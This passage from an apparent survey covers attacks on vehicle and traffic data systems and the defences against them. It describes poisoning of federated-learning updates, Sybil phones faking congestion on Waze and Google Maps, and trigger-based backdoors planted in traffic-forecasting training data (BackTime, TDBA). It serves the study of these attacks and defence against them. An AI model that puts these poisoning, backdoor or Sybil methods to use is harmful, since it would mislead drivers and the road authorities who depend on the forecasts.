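| Alteration | 5% malicious | 20% malicious | 20% malicious, with STDLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 45.4 | 38.2 | 52.2 |
| Wrong box | 35.8 | 18.1 | 52.2 |
| Object marked absent | 45.0 | 37.6 | 52.3 |

The score for cars fell by less than three points, so a developer who checked only overall performance might miss the attack. The images were general photographs, not driving footage, which limits how far the result applies to vehicles.

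STDLens first groups the updates into two clusters. It then checks how much each participant's updates change between rounds, because the malicious ones kept pointing in nearly the same direction while honest ones varied. It puts borderline participants on a watchlist and removes them only if they repeatedly fall in the uncertain zone. Honest updates from cars that drive the same route every day might vary less, but the experiment did not cover this case.

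Liu and Papadimitratos tested a task closer to driving, in which 100 simulated vehicles learned to classify road surfaces from real camera images. The server selected 20 vehicles in each of 60 rounds. Thirty of the 100 were malicious and relabelled images of water-covered roads as dry. The table shows results for one network, DenseNet-121. The Krum rule keeps only the update with the smallest total distance to the others.

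| Aggregation | Water classified correctly | Water classified as dry | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 78% | 5% | 86% |
| Plain averaging | 30% | 41% | 79% |
| Median | 26% | 32% | 79% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 38% | 79% |
| Krum | 28% | 28% | 66% |
| FedTrident | 75% | 6% | 85% |

A car that misclassifies standing water as dry road may not slow down in time. But the attack lowered overall accuracy by only seven points, because five of the six surface classes kept their correct labels.

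The FedTrident defence relies on the fact that flipping labels from water to dry mainly affects the parts of the model's final layer that represent those two classes. In each round, it identifies the two classes whose updates are unusually large and point in conflicting directions. It then divides the vehicles into two groups by their updates for those classes and discards the updates from the denser group, because attackers with the same aim tend to send similar updates. It bars vehicles that repeatedly fall into that group from taking part.

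Excluding a vehicle does not undo its earlier influence, so the server also subtracts its past contributions:

θ_repaired = θ − (1 / M) Σₜ Δₐ,ₜ.

Here Δₐ,ₜ is the excluded vehicle's update in each round t where the server accepted it, and M is the average number of updates accepted in those rounds. The repair is approximate because honest vehicles had already trained on the corrupted model. In tests on three networks, exclusion raised the share of the attacked class classified correctly by an average of 11 percentage points compared with detection alone, and the repair added another five.

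Across six networks and three classification tasks, models defended by FedTrident recognised 81% of the attacked class, compared with 76% when there was no attack. One possible reason for this unexpected improvement is that FedTrident rejects a new model if recognition of the suspected class falls sharply, which favours that class. Overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 80% without an attack.

### When the attack type matters more than the rule

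*An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compared 14 aggregation rules on traffic-light images over 200 training rounds. Five of the 20 participants were malicious. The table shows accuracy for five of the rules. In the scaling attack, malicious participants trained on data with a backdoor and then enlarged their updates. The Krum attack uses updates designed to mislead the Krum rule.

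| Aggregation | No attack | Label flipping | Scaling attack | Krum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 99.7% | 51.3% | 99.8% |
| Median | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Krum | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 84.3% |
| FoolsGold | 51.2% | 51.2% | 97.2% | 45.9% |

Flipping labels had almost no effect in this study, even with plain averaging, but enlarged updates halved plain averaging's accuracy. Accuracy remained good with the median and the trimmed mean, as the example with −20 would suggest. However, the study reports only overall accuracy for the scaling attack, so it does not show whether either rule removed the backdoor.

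### Why honest vehicles disagree

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum assume that honest updates resemble one another. Vehicles in different places violate this assumption because they see different roads, weather and signs. In *Argos* (2025), where each vehicle trained only on the traffic signs it encountered, uneven data alone slowed learning and reduced final accuracy.

Uneven data also made attacks on the road-surface models more effective. With plain averaging, another network, EfficientNet-B1, classified 19% of water images as dry when the vehicles had similar mixes of data and 33% when the mixes differed strongly.

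The median and trimmed mean failed less badly in a test with EfficientNet-B1 than they did with DenseNet-121. In this test, the attackers changed their target class during training. Models trained with either rule recognised about half of the water images, compared with 37% for plain averaging. The model trained with Krum recognised only 3% and classified 67% as dry. This is probably because honest updates were scattered while the attackers' were close together, so the update nearest to the others, which Krum selects, often came from an attacker.

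Krum did much better in the experiment by Garg and colleagues, in which 40 vehicles learned to predict the path ahead from camera images. Four of the vehicles were malicious, and the server selected ten vehicles per round. The table shows the average prediction error over the last ten of 30 rounds, where lower is better. FLStealth, the researchers' own model poisoning attack, makes the malicious update as damaging as possible while keeping it close to an honest one.

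| Aggregation | No attack | Label flipping | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.1 | 7.9 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 million |
| Krum | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.4 |

The two experiments differ in several ways, but how they divided the data probably matters most. Garg and colleagues distributed their images at random, so every vehicle had a similar mix. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a real vehicle's consecutive images show similar surroundings and weather.

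Random selection can also put more attackers in a round than a defence can handle, even if the defence can handle the average number. The trimmed mean in this experiment dropped two updates from each end, but a round could include all four attackers. The chance of selecting at least three of them is about 4% in any one round, but about 72% at least once over 30 rounds. Chow and colleagues show a round in which six of the ten selected participants were malicious, although only 20% of all participants were, so a defence that always removes the smaller group would have removed the honest participants.

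### The cost to rare but correct observations

Suppose eight vehicles drive in a mild city and two in icy mountains. For a parameter that helps the model recognise ice, the city vehicles send updates of 0 and the mountain vehicles send +5. The average is +1, so the model learns a little about ice. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end. Both rules discard what the mountain vehicles learned, although nothing in the city vehicles' data contradicts it.

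It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether the two unusual vehicles detected ice or reported it falsely. A stricter rule removes more false updates, but it also removes more of the rare observations that are a main reason for combining data from many places. Road-safety models depend on these observations because dangerous conditions are often uncommon.

Mistakes do more harm when they can lead to a vehicle being excluded. FedTrident starts each vehicle with a rating of 0.80 and deducts 0.15 the first time it flags an update, 0.30 the second time in a row and 0.45 the third, so it excludes a new vehicle after three consecutive flags. If an honest vehicle works in an unusual area, wrongful flags will not be independent, since the same roads may make it look suspicious every time. The study does not report how many honest vehicles FedTrident excluded.

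A server could instead test each update on its own labelled data. One such defence kept the error at 3.0 under FLStealth in the path-prediction experiment. But the server's test images came from the same dataset as the vehicles' images, and the researchers supplied the number of vehicles to exclude. A server without images of ice could not distinguish a useful update about ice from a harmful one.

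### One vehicle with many votes

Aggregation rules count identities, so a Sybil attack can give a small minority of vehicles a majority of the updates. If the attacker in the ten-vehicle example had ten identities instead of one, there would be ten updates of −20 and nine of +1. The median would then be −20, and a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end would be about −10.1.

Standard federated averaging gives more weight to updates from vehicles with more data, but a vehicle can lie about how much it has. Liu and Papadimitratos avoid this by giving every accepted update equal weight, although this makes each additional identity more valuable to an attacker.

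FoolsGold is designed to limit Sybil attacks by giving less weight to participants whose updates are too similar. An attacker can respond by varying the updates, and honest vehicles with similar data may lose influence. In the traffic-light experiment, the model trained with FoolsGold was only 51.2% accurate even without an attack. CONTRA, another similarity-based rule, had exactly the same accuracy, which suggests that each model gave every image the same answer.

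A more direct remedy is to let each physical vehicle take part in training as only one participant. This requires the server or a certificate authority to detect when two pseudonyms belong to the same vehicle. FedTrident requires a similar link because it rates each vehicle across rounds, and the vehicle may change pseudonyms during that time. Liu and Papadimitratos propose linking a vehicle's contributions within one training process but not across separate ones.

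### Private updates and inspection

A model update can reveal information about the images and messages used to compute it. Secure aggregation protects this information by hiding the individual updates and giving the server only their sum. In the ten-vehicle example, the server would receive −11 whether one vehicle had sent −20 or all ten had sent −1.1. It therefore could not calculate a median, exclude the attacker or later subtract the attacker's contributions.

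*Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) proposes a framework that monitors how each vehicle's training develops by inspecting its successive updates. Access to these updates gives the defender more evidence but also reveals more about each vehicle's data over time. The researchers tested the framework on models that predict traffic speeds on road segments.

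Secure multiparty computation is a compromise in which several servers each receive an encoded share of every update and calculate the result together, without any of them seeing a complete update. The servers can also apply a defence during the calculation. Mia and Amini did this with FLTrust, which gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server has trained on its own data. Training took longer to converge, and the method still depends on the server having data from the conditions the vehicles encounter.

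## Phone location data: false congestion in traffic maps

Navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze collect positions and speeds from drivers' phones and use them to show congestion and choose routes. Like federated-learning servers, they combine contributions from many people they cannot vet, so an attacker who imitates enough slow-moving phones can make a clear road look jammed. This is decision-time falsification, usually by a black-box attacker. Attackers can feed any position to the apps on their own phones, so they do not need to counterfeit satellite signals.

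### From phone traces to routes

The service matches each reported position to a road, estimates the road's current speed from recent reports, and calculates

travel time = road length / estimated speed.

A navigation service adds up the travel times along each possible route and recommends the fastest. Services use a moving window of recent reports because traffic data soon go out of date (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025, *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*). They can also use historical patterns. Google Maps predicts arrival times with a graph neural network, a model that learns how conditions on connected roads affect one another.

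Public information about how services filter out false reports is limited. Söderhäll and colleagues know of no commercial service that detects or blocks fake users. One service, Sboing, discards reports that lie far from the rest, but an attacker with enough phones can create a cluster of false reports that passes as normal.

### When false phones outnumber real ones

Suppose 20 phones correctly report 50 km/h on a road and an attacker adds phones that report 5 km/h. The table shows the speed the service would estimate under three rules.

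| False phones | Mean | Median | Waze's rule, as inferred by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 10 | 35 km/h | 50 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 30 | 23 km/h | 5 km/h | 12 km/h |

The median fully protects the estimate against ten false phones but offers no protection against thirty. Once false phones are in the majority, the median gives a worse estimate than the mean because it ignores the honest minority. On a 1 km road with a true travel time of 72 seconds, thirty false phones raise the estimate to 157 seconds using the mean and 12 minutes using the median. An outlier filter also fails because the honest phones are now the outliers.

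The last column comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ghost Riders*, who sent groups of fast and slow virtual cars past the same point on Waze's map. The displayed speeds fitted the formula

speed = (N₁S₁ + N₂S̄) / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ and S₁ are the size and speed of the larger group, N₂ is the size of the smaller group, and S̄ is the mean speed of all the cars. This rule favours the majority without ignoring the minority. In the example, the estimate drops from 39 to 16 km/h as the number of false phones rises from 19 to 21.

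An attacker may not need a majority of the phones. If a service averages individual reports, slow phones count for more because they stay on the road longer. At one report per second, a phone that crosses a 1 km road at 50 km/h sends 72 reports, while one at 5 km/h sends 720. With 20 genuine phones at 50 km/h, ten false phones at 5 km/h would lower the average of all reports to 12.5 km/h, compared with 35 km/h if the service counted each phone once.

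### Ninety-nine phones on Google Maps

In 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand phones through the streets in a handcart, and the streets turned from green to red on Google Maps. According to Android Authority, each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. Weckert told the site that the work was an example of how small, simple hacks can defeat complex systems.

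The false jam disappeared if the cart stopped or if a single vehicle passed at normal speed. Under a simple majority rule, the 99 phones would have outweighed that vehicle, so Google must have used a different method. It may have counted phones so close together as one vehicle, or given more weight to fast phones, since one fast car is good evidence that a road is clear.

According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*, the work diverted cars to other routes. The effect on traffic was probably small, because the trick worked only on an otherwise empty street.

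Google responded with a joke about travelling by "car or cart or camel". It also told CarAdvice that its traffic data came from various sources, and that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India and Indonesia. It did not announce a specific fix.

### Virtual cars on Waze

Weckert needed a real phone for every false report, but software can imitate phones much more cheaply. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, 2014) described the first such Sybil attack on a navigation service. The attack created false jams on Waze and changed its recommended routes.

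Wang and colleagues tested how far virtual cars could distort Waze's traffic map. To avoid affecting real drivers, they used quiet rural roads, mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped if a real Waze user came near. One slow virtual car was always enough to make Waze show a jam on an empty road, both in the first tests in Texas and on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. Waze showed congestion at speeds below 40 mph on highways, 20 mph on local roads and 15 mph on residential streets.

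A false jam lasted 25–30 minutes if nobody else drove past, but cleared within 2–5 minutes once the estimated speed returned to normal. An attacker could keep the jam from clearing by sending the slow cars round again. In a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map even though two fast ones also passed every ten minutes. In the largest test, a single server ran 1,000 virtual cars on a secluded highway. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted for the rest of the hour-long test.

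The false jams also changed the route that Waze gave to the researchers' test user. Waze rerouted the user only when it estimated that a detour would be faster, so a driver with no faster alternative would have stayed on the original road.

False accidents and roadworks on Waze appeared on Google Maps after about two minutes, but false congestion did not. *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* (2022), by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, describes attacks on Google Maps itself. Söderhäll and colleagues cite it as evidence that an attacker can place fictitious phones on any road, at any speed, without going there. Such an attack removes the main practical limit on Weckert's method, the need to carry real phones along the street.

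### What Waze changed

*Ghost Riders* also showed that attackers could use virtual cars to track real Waze users, and most of Waze's changes addressed this privacy problem. By October 2015, the app reported users' positions only while they were driving. Waze later removed an identifier that had allowed attackers to recognise the same person on different trips.

Two other changes made virtual cars harder to create but did not prevent them. In 2016, Waze disguised the messages between its app and its server, but the researchers decoded them within a day. Waze also began requiring verification by text message before showing identifiable information about nearby users, and the researchers passed this check with a temporary phone number. None of the changes they describe altered how Waze calculates speeds.

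### How a false jam causes a real one

Traffic models usually assume that a road's travel time rises steeply as it fills up. A standard formula is

travel time = f × [1 + b(n/c)ᵖ],

where f is the travel time on an empty road, n the traffic, c the capacity, and b and p are constants, often 0.15 and 4.

Suppose a main road takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 2,000 cars per hour, while a side road to the same place takes 12 minutes and has a capacity of 1,000. At first, 2,000 cars per hour use the main road and 400 use the side road. False phones then make the main road appear to take 19 minutes, and drivers who trust the service move to the side road until it also takes about 19 minutes.

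| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the main road | 2,000 per hour | 1,000 per hour |
| True time on the main road | 11.5 min | 10.1 min |
| Cars on the side road | 400 per hour | 1,400 per hour |
| True time on the side road | 12.0 min | 18.9 min |
| Average time for all drivers | 11.6 min | 15.2 min |

Diverted drivers cause a real jam on the side road, and the average journey takes 31% longer. Drivers who ignore the service and stay on the main road save more than a minute, so an attacker could be motivated by a faster trip as well as by causing disruption. The attack also becomes easier to maintain, because the diverted drivers no longer report the main road's true speed.

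### Simulated attacks on a city

Creating such a jam among real drivers would be unethical, so Söderhäll and colleagues simulated one in Ingolstadt, Germany. The simulation covered 24 hours and 187,500 vehicles, half of which used a fictional navigation service. The service averaged speeds over five minutes, updated its estimates every 30 seconds, and did not filter out fake users.

The researchers first tried to divert a single driver. One false phone was enough on each of three roads with no other users of the service, but a road with real users required four. Blocking two or three consecutive roads took six or twelve phones per road, and the phones also had to move more slowly. The number required depended partly on the alternative routes, because a driver would leave the original route only if the false jam made it look slower than the next-best one.

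The researchers then ran 54 larger attacks at different places and times, each lasting 20, 40 or 60 minutes. On average, false phones made up only about 3% of the service's users across the city, but 76% of the users on the attacked roads. A service that looked for a suspicious share of users only at the city level might therefore miss false phones even on roads where they were a large majority.

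On average, drivers who avoided the attacked roads spent 20% longer on the part of the route that changed. If that part normally took 5 minutes of a 20-minute journey, the whole journey would take only 5% longer. The 20% figure excludes drivers who still used the attacked roads, for whom the study found no clear trend.

Attacking the main routes between two parts of the city caused delays more consistently than attacking several roads on one route, where drivers could often find an easy detour. Some morning attacks reduced the time that diverted drivers lost to traffic, because a false jam can occasionally move drivers onto a road where the service should have been sending more of them.

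### Invented journeys

Some services also try to prevent congestion by spreading drivers across several routes. An attacker can mislead them by faking journeys rather than slow cars. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Cyber Resilience Against Deceptive Information Attacks* (2024) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker submits false travel requests, and the service recommends routes based on both real and false requests. The attacker aims to put a chosen number of real drivers on a particular road using as few false requests as possible.

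If d real and dᵃ false travellers request the same journey, the expected number of real drivers on a recommended route is

real drivers = [d / (d + dᵃ)] × all travellers assigned to the route.

Suppose 100 real drivers want to make the same journey and the main road has room for all of them. If the attacker adds 100 false requests, the service may send half of the 200 apparent travellers along a slower road. On average, 50 of those diverted will be real drivers who could have used the main road.

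### Checking that a phone is really there

Robust averages fail when most of the reports are false, so a service needs a way to limit how many phones one attacker can imitate. Wang and colleagues propose using encounters between phones to do this. When two phones appear to be close together, the service has one broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other send back what it receives. In road tests, the exchange succeeded 98% of the time at distances below 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

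Over time, these encounters between phones form a network. Real phones have links to many others, while virtual phones can have links only to the attacker's own devices. An algorithm starts from a few trusted points, such as known Wi-Fi networks in hotels, and ranks any group with few links to the rest of the network as suspicious.

The researchers simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 virtual ones. When all the virtual phones were connected to real users through one physical device, the algorithm ranked a random virtual phone as more suspicious than a random real one over 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 physical devices to reduce this to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The algorithm was less reliable for small groups, at 90% for a group of 20. This matters because a few phones can be enough to fake congestion on a quiet road.

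The check would also do little against an attack like Weckert's, because his 99 phones were on the street and could have exchanged codes with the phones of passing drivers. It makes large attacks expensive, but it cannot establish that a real phone is in a car.

Other proposed detectors look for artificial movement, although an attacker could avoid some of their tests by replaying a genuine trip. The National Supercomputer Centre's *Detecting Sybil and Fake Users in mobile crowdsensing systems* (2025) describes a Swedish research project, scheduled to run until March 2026, to build a machine-learning detector.

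### Detection as a game

An attacker who knows how a detector works can adapt to it. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, therefore model detection as a game. The attacker adds a false delay a to the true travel time w of each road, so drivers and the detector both see

reported time = w + a.

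The attacker wants to maximise everyone's total travel time. The detector uses recent travel times across the network to decide whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, while a false alarm carries a fixed penalty. Larger false delays divert more drivers but are easier to detect.

The researchers trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, then trained a detector against it, and repeated the process. Each new policy played against a mixture of the opponent's earlier ones. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

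The tests used a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road links, and two smaller artificial networks. Against the strongest trained attacker, the detector did 14% better than the best alternative in Sioux Falls, and 4% and 34% better on the artificial networks. How much delay remained is less clear, because the results section reports that the detector limits deviations in travel time "by" 38% in Sioux Falls, while the conclusion gives a limit "to" 34%.

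The detector's performance is also limited by the attacks it trained against. The method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if each side always finds its best response, but reinforcement learning only approximates that response, so a stronger attack might exist. The model assumes that an alarm immediately restores correct travel times, whereas a real service would have to fall back on historical averages or trusted sensors.

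Some false information reaches drivers without passing through the service. Eghtesad and colleagues cite *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (2021), by Waniek and others, for the use of malicious text messages to influence drivers' routes. Monitoring travel times could detect only the resulting traffic.

### Where to place trusted sensors

A road authority cannot check every road with its own sensors. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) examines which areas the authority should check first, for example with surveillance drones that have limited flight time. In the paper's model, a planner knows a list of possible attacks but not which one is under way.

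The method first calculates the best routes under each attack and groups together attacks that call for similar routes, since the planner does not need to tell those apart. It then places sensors where they best distinguish the groups, within a fixed budget. For two attacks on a single road, the measure of difference is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ is the average amount of false traffic that each attack adds and σ is its standard deviation. The method gives priority to the pair of attacks that is hardest to distinguish, then to the average over all pairs.

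The researchers tested this on a model of Anaheim, California, with 416 nodes and 914 road links. They divided it into 27 postcode areas and considered one attack on each. Sensors in five of the areas were enough to bring the total travel cost close to its minimum. Choosing the areas for sensors at random could lead to a much higher cost.

The result is not very general because the planner controlled traffic on only eight routes between two pairs of places. Attacks in all but seven areas left the best routes unchanged. The simulated attacks were also extreme. They added false traffic equal to 30 times each road's capacity, so a simple limit on plausible traffic would have exposed them without any sensors.

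Yu and colleagues deliberately avoid modelling the worst possible attacker, which they argue leads to overcautious decisions. Their model is therefore not a game, because the attacker does not react to the sensors. A small invented example shows what changes if the attacker does. Suppose that a false jam costs drivers 300 hours on road A or 100 hours on road B, and that a drone over the right road prevents all of the loss. If the drone always watches A, the attacker chooses B and causes a loss of 100 hours. If the drone watches A at random 75% of the time and B otherwise, the expected loss is 75 hours whichever road the attacker chooses:

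A: 0.25 × 300 = 75 and B: 0.75 × 100 = 75.

Unpredictable checks therefore reduce the loss without a second drone. Fixed sensors cannot move, but an authority could keep their locations secret.

### False traces in stored data

The experiments on Waze and Google Maps altered live maps and, for Waze, the route of a test user. The delays to other drivers come from simulations. None of these studies tests whether false traces do lasting damage to a model later trained on them. Söderhäll and colleagues used only live data because they had no historical data for their simulated service.

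A single attack would probably have little effect on a long record of speeds. If a service averaged the speed on a road at 8 a.m. over 50 Mondays, one false reading of 5 km/h and 49 true readings of 50 km/h would give an average of 49.1 km/h. An attacker could have a larger effect by repeating the attack every week or by choosing a quiet road with few genuine readings.

Removing the fake phones' data from the archive would not fully repair it. In the example with two roads, honest drivers on the side road would have recorded a real jam. Those records are accurate, but a model trained on them could learn to predict congestion that occurred only because of the attack. The service could exclude these records only if it knew when the attack took place and which roads the diverted drivers used.

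## Road detectors: hidden triggers in traffic forecasts

False phone positions can damage a forecasting model only if the service stores them and later trains on them. Someone who can edit a road authority's stored detector readings could directly plant a backdoor that makes the model forecast whatever traffic the attacker chooses.

### How a forecaster learns from many detectors

Most experiments use extracts from PeMS, the Caltrans system that stores California's freeway detector data. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three extracts. PEMS03 covers 358 detectors over 91 days, PEMS04 covers 307 over 59 days, and PEMS08 covers 170 over 62 days. Each detector supplies one reading every five minutes, or 288 a day.

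The usual task is to forecast the next 12 readings of every detector from the last 12, so the model sees one hour and predicts the next. It learns from all the detectors at once because traffic at one often helps to predict traffic at another. Training solves

minimise over θ: the average over t of ℓ(f_θ(X[t−12 : t]), X[t : t+12]),

where X[a : b] holds all detectors' readings from step a up to, but not including, step b, and ℓ measures the forecast error. The correct answer for each hour is simply the next hour of the same record.

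The training windows overlap because each starts one step after the last. A single reading therefore belongs to 24 windows, 12 times as part of the past and 12 times as part of the future. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, give the general rule. With L past steps and H future steps, an alteration k steps long enters

L + H + k − 1

windows. One hour of false readings thus enters 12 + 12 + 12 − 1 = 35 training windows.

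### Falsifying a few live detectors

Early attacks on traffic forecasting models altered a model's live inputs rather than its training data. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) falsified live speeds from 10% of the 325 detectors in a San Francisco Bay Area dataset. Each false speed could differ from the true one by up to half the full speed range.

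An attacker who wants to make a forecast wrong does not know what the right one would be. Liu and colleagues therefore used the model's own forecast, with a little random noise, as a substitute for the future. They calculated how strongly each detector's readings affected the error, selected the most influential detectors, and repeatedly applied

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) · S).

Here α is the step size, S is 1 for selected detectors and 0 for the rest, and "clip" keeps the change to each reading within the permitted limit.

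The mean forecast error on the Bay Area dataset roughly tripled, from 1.98 to 6.13. The paper's headline figure of 67.8% divides the increase by the error after the attack, which makes the increase look smaller. On a Los Angeles dataset, the error rose only from 6.35 to 7.94 at most. The choice of detectors mattered little. The same method still raised the Bay Area error to 5.90 with randomly chosen detectors, so an attack may be almost as effective when the attacker can reach only certain detectors.

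Training the model on falsified readings reduced the error under four simpler attacks from 6.2 to about 2.5, and raised the error on genuine data only from 2.03 to 2.09. The reported defence test does not include the strongest attack.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, assumed a black-box attacker. The attacker estimates the direction of greatest harm by comparing two trial forecasts with opposite random changes:

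gradient ≈ [Φ(U + cΔ) − Φ(U − cΔ)] / (2cΔ),

where U is the current falsification, Δ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, c is a small number, and Φ is the total effect on the forecasts. The attack ran for up to 30,000 rounds, which means 60,000 trial forecasts. In practice, the attacker would need a copy of the model or a service that accepts invented inputs. The attacker could also lower readings all the way to zero, which a simple check should catch.

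Zhu and colleagues also proved that in a graph convolutional network with L layers, a false reading can affect forecasts only up to L links away, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring detectors. Most such traffic models have three layers or fewer. In tests on Los Angeles detectors and Hong Kong roads, the effect was mostly confined to the attacked location and those one or two links away. To disrupt a whole network, an attacker would therefore have to falsify readings from detectors scattered across it.

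### BackTime: a trigger and a false continuation

Lin and colleagues moved the attack to the training data. Their attacker can edit the training series but does not know which model the victim will train on it. Their attack, BackTime, makes two consecutive changes to the records of selected detectors. It adds a trigger, which is a small fluctuation lasting four steps (20 minutes), and then a false continuation lasting seven steps (35 minutes), such as a rise followed by a fall. The model learns to forecast the false continuation whenever it sees the trigger, so the attacker later needs to insert only the trigger into the live readings.

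The false continuation that follows a trigger is part of the traffic record, so it has to look plausible, whereas an image backdoor can use any false label. BackTime keeps the trigger within 0.2 standard deviations of the last genuine reading and the continuation within 0.4. The attacker also has to work in real time, because the trigger must be ready before the readings it replaces reach the traffic centre. BackTime therefore generates the trigger only from earlier data.

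The method first trains an ordinary forecaster and finds the moments it predicts worst, because experiments showed these are the easiest to poison. A graph neural network then generates the triggers, using similarities between detectors. As in other bi-level attacks, the algorithm alternates between retraining a stand-in model and improving the false data.

Because the windows overlap, the 11 altered steps appear in 34 of them. Only seven of those have the whole trigger in the past and at least part of the false continuation in the future, and only one of the seven has the whole continuation in the future. BackTime therefore weights each window based on how much of the continuation it contains.

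In the main tests, the attacker altered 30% of the detectors and started poisoning events at 3% of the time steps. Each event changes 11 steps, so the share of altered steps can be much higher than 3%. PEMS03 has about 15,700 training steps, so 3% is about 470 events and up to 5,200 altered steps. That is up to a third of the training record of each of the 107 attacked detectors, or up to a tenth of all readings in the training set.

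On the PEMS03 dataset, with the trigger present, forecasts from three poisoned models differed from the attacker's pattern by an average of 17.5 vehicles per five minutes, compared with 35.6 for clean models. The clean models received no trigger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the poisoning. A randomly generated trigger reduced the difference to 22.0, which suggests that much of the effect does not require a sophisticated trigger. Poisoning raised the error on ordinary data only from 17.3 to 18.2.

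Two anomaly detectors could not find the altered periods. Their AUC on the three traffic datasets was 0.50–0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Delayed effects and other variants

In BackTime, the false pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same moment on every attacked detector. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TDBA, an attack that removes both restrictions. Its triggers encode when the false pattern should appear, and the delay can differ between detectors.

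One illustration is set in the evening rush hour. A trigger at about 18:00 produces a forecast of congestion on the main road an hour later, on the alternative routes half an hour earlier, and around metro stations after two and a half hours. This is a scenario rather than an experiment, and its longest delay exceeds the usual one-hour forecast. *BadTime* (2025) lists 12 steps as the longest forecast that either BackTime or TDBA attacks, and extends the range to 720 steps, which would be two and a half days at five-minute intervals.

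Obioma and colleagues describe two other variants, which mainly change where the poison goes and what the trigger looks like. DEBA-MTS trains a network to compress and reconstruct the series, and uses the reconstruction errors to choose which detectors and periods to poison. It then inserts a fixed trigger followed by BackTime's continuation. IFBA chooses detectors and times by their frequency patterns and generates a trigger that fits the surrounding traffic.

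### Why defences for classifiers transfer poorly

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted 13 backdoor defences from classification to forecasting and found two main reasons why they fail.

The first is dilution. Many defences score a whole training sample, but a forecasting sample contains every detector, and most of them are clean. If 107 of 358 detectors are poisoned, the other 251 dominate the score. Defences that try to reconstruct the trigger have the same problem when they search across all detectors.

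The second concerns training errors. Some defences assume that a model learns poisoned samples at a noticeably different speed from clean ones. In forecasting, the errors on poisoned and clean samples became similar within the first few passes through the data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because the model predicts continuous values rather than choosing a class, and because overlapping windows contain different amounts of poison.

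The table shows some of their results for BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over three models. A larger distance from the attacker's pattern is better for the defender.

| Defence | Needs trusted clean data | Distance from attacker's pattern | Error on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Spectral signatures | No | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.2 | 18.9 |
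| Fine-pruning | Yes | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| TimeGuard | No | 39.3 | 18.0 |

Fine-tuning and fine-pruning helped somewhat, but both require trusted clean data, and a road authority that had such data could train on it from the start. Three methods for detecting triggers in live inputs did no better than guessing.

TimeGuard, the researchers' own defence, assesses each detector separately. It starts training on the periods and detectors that look most reliable and gradually adds others, avoiding windows that closely resemble suspicious ones. The scores in the table measure how far forecasts are from the attacker's pattern, not from the true traffic, so TimeGuard's high score does not by itself show that its forecasts were accurate when the trigger was present.

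### What a backdoor needs in the training data

Obioma and colleagues' defence, SafeTime, looks for the false continuation instead of the trigger. It is based on a short proof. Let X be the past hour and Y₀ the traffic that would naturally have followed. T is 1 if the past hour ends with a trigger and 0 otherwise, and Δ is the attacker's change to the following hour. The training data then contain

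Y = Y₀ + TΔ.

A forecaster trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average outcome for each history, E[Y | X]. For histories that contain the trigger, this is

f*(X) = E[Y₀ | X] + E[Δ | X].

The first term is the ordinary forecast, and the second is the backdoor. If the attacker's changes average to zero for a given history, they do not change the best forecast.

Suppose that 200 vehicles would normally pass a detector after a traffic history containing the trigger. If the attacker adds 30, 50 and 70 vehicles to the recorded count on three occasions, the model learns to predict 250. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts 50 at random, the model still predicts 200. The attacker can vary the false counts, but they must differ from the normal counts on average, and each additional poisoned example makes that average difference easier to estimate.

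The proof describes an ideal forecaster with unlimited data and applies only to squared error. A model trained on absolute error predicts the median instead of the mean. If the attacker added 50 vehicles in 60% of cases and subtracted 75 in the other 40%, the average change would be zero, but the median forecast would rise by 50. The main experiments used a loss between squared and absolute error, so the proof does not strictly cover them. The researchers therefore repeated some tests with each of the two, and SafeTime remained effective on the traffic data.

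### Comparing the same time on other days

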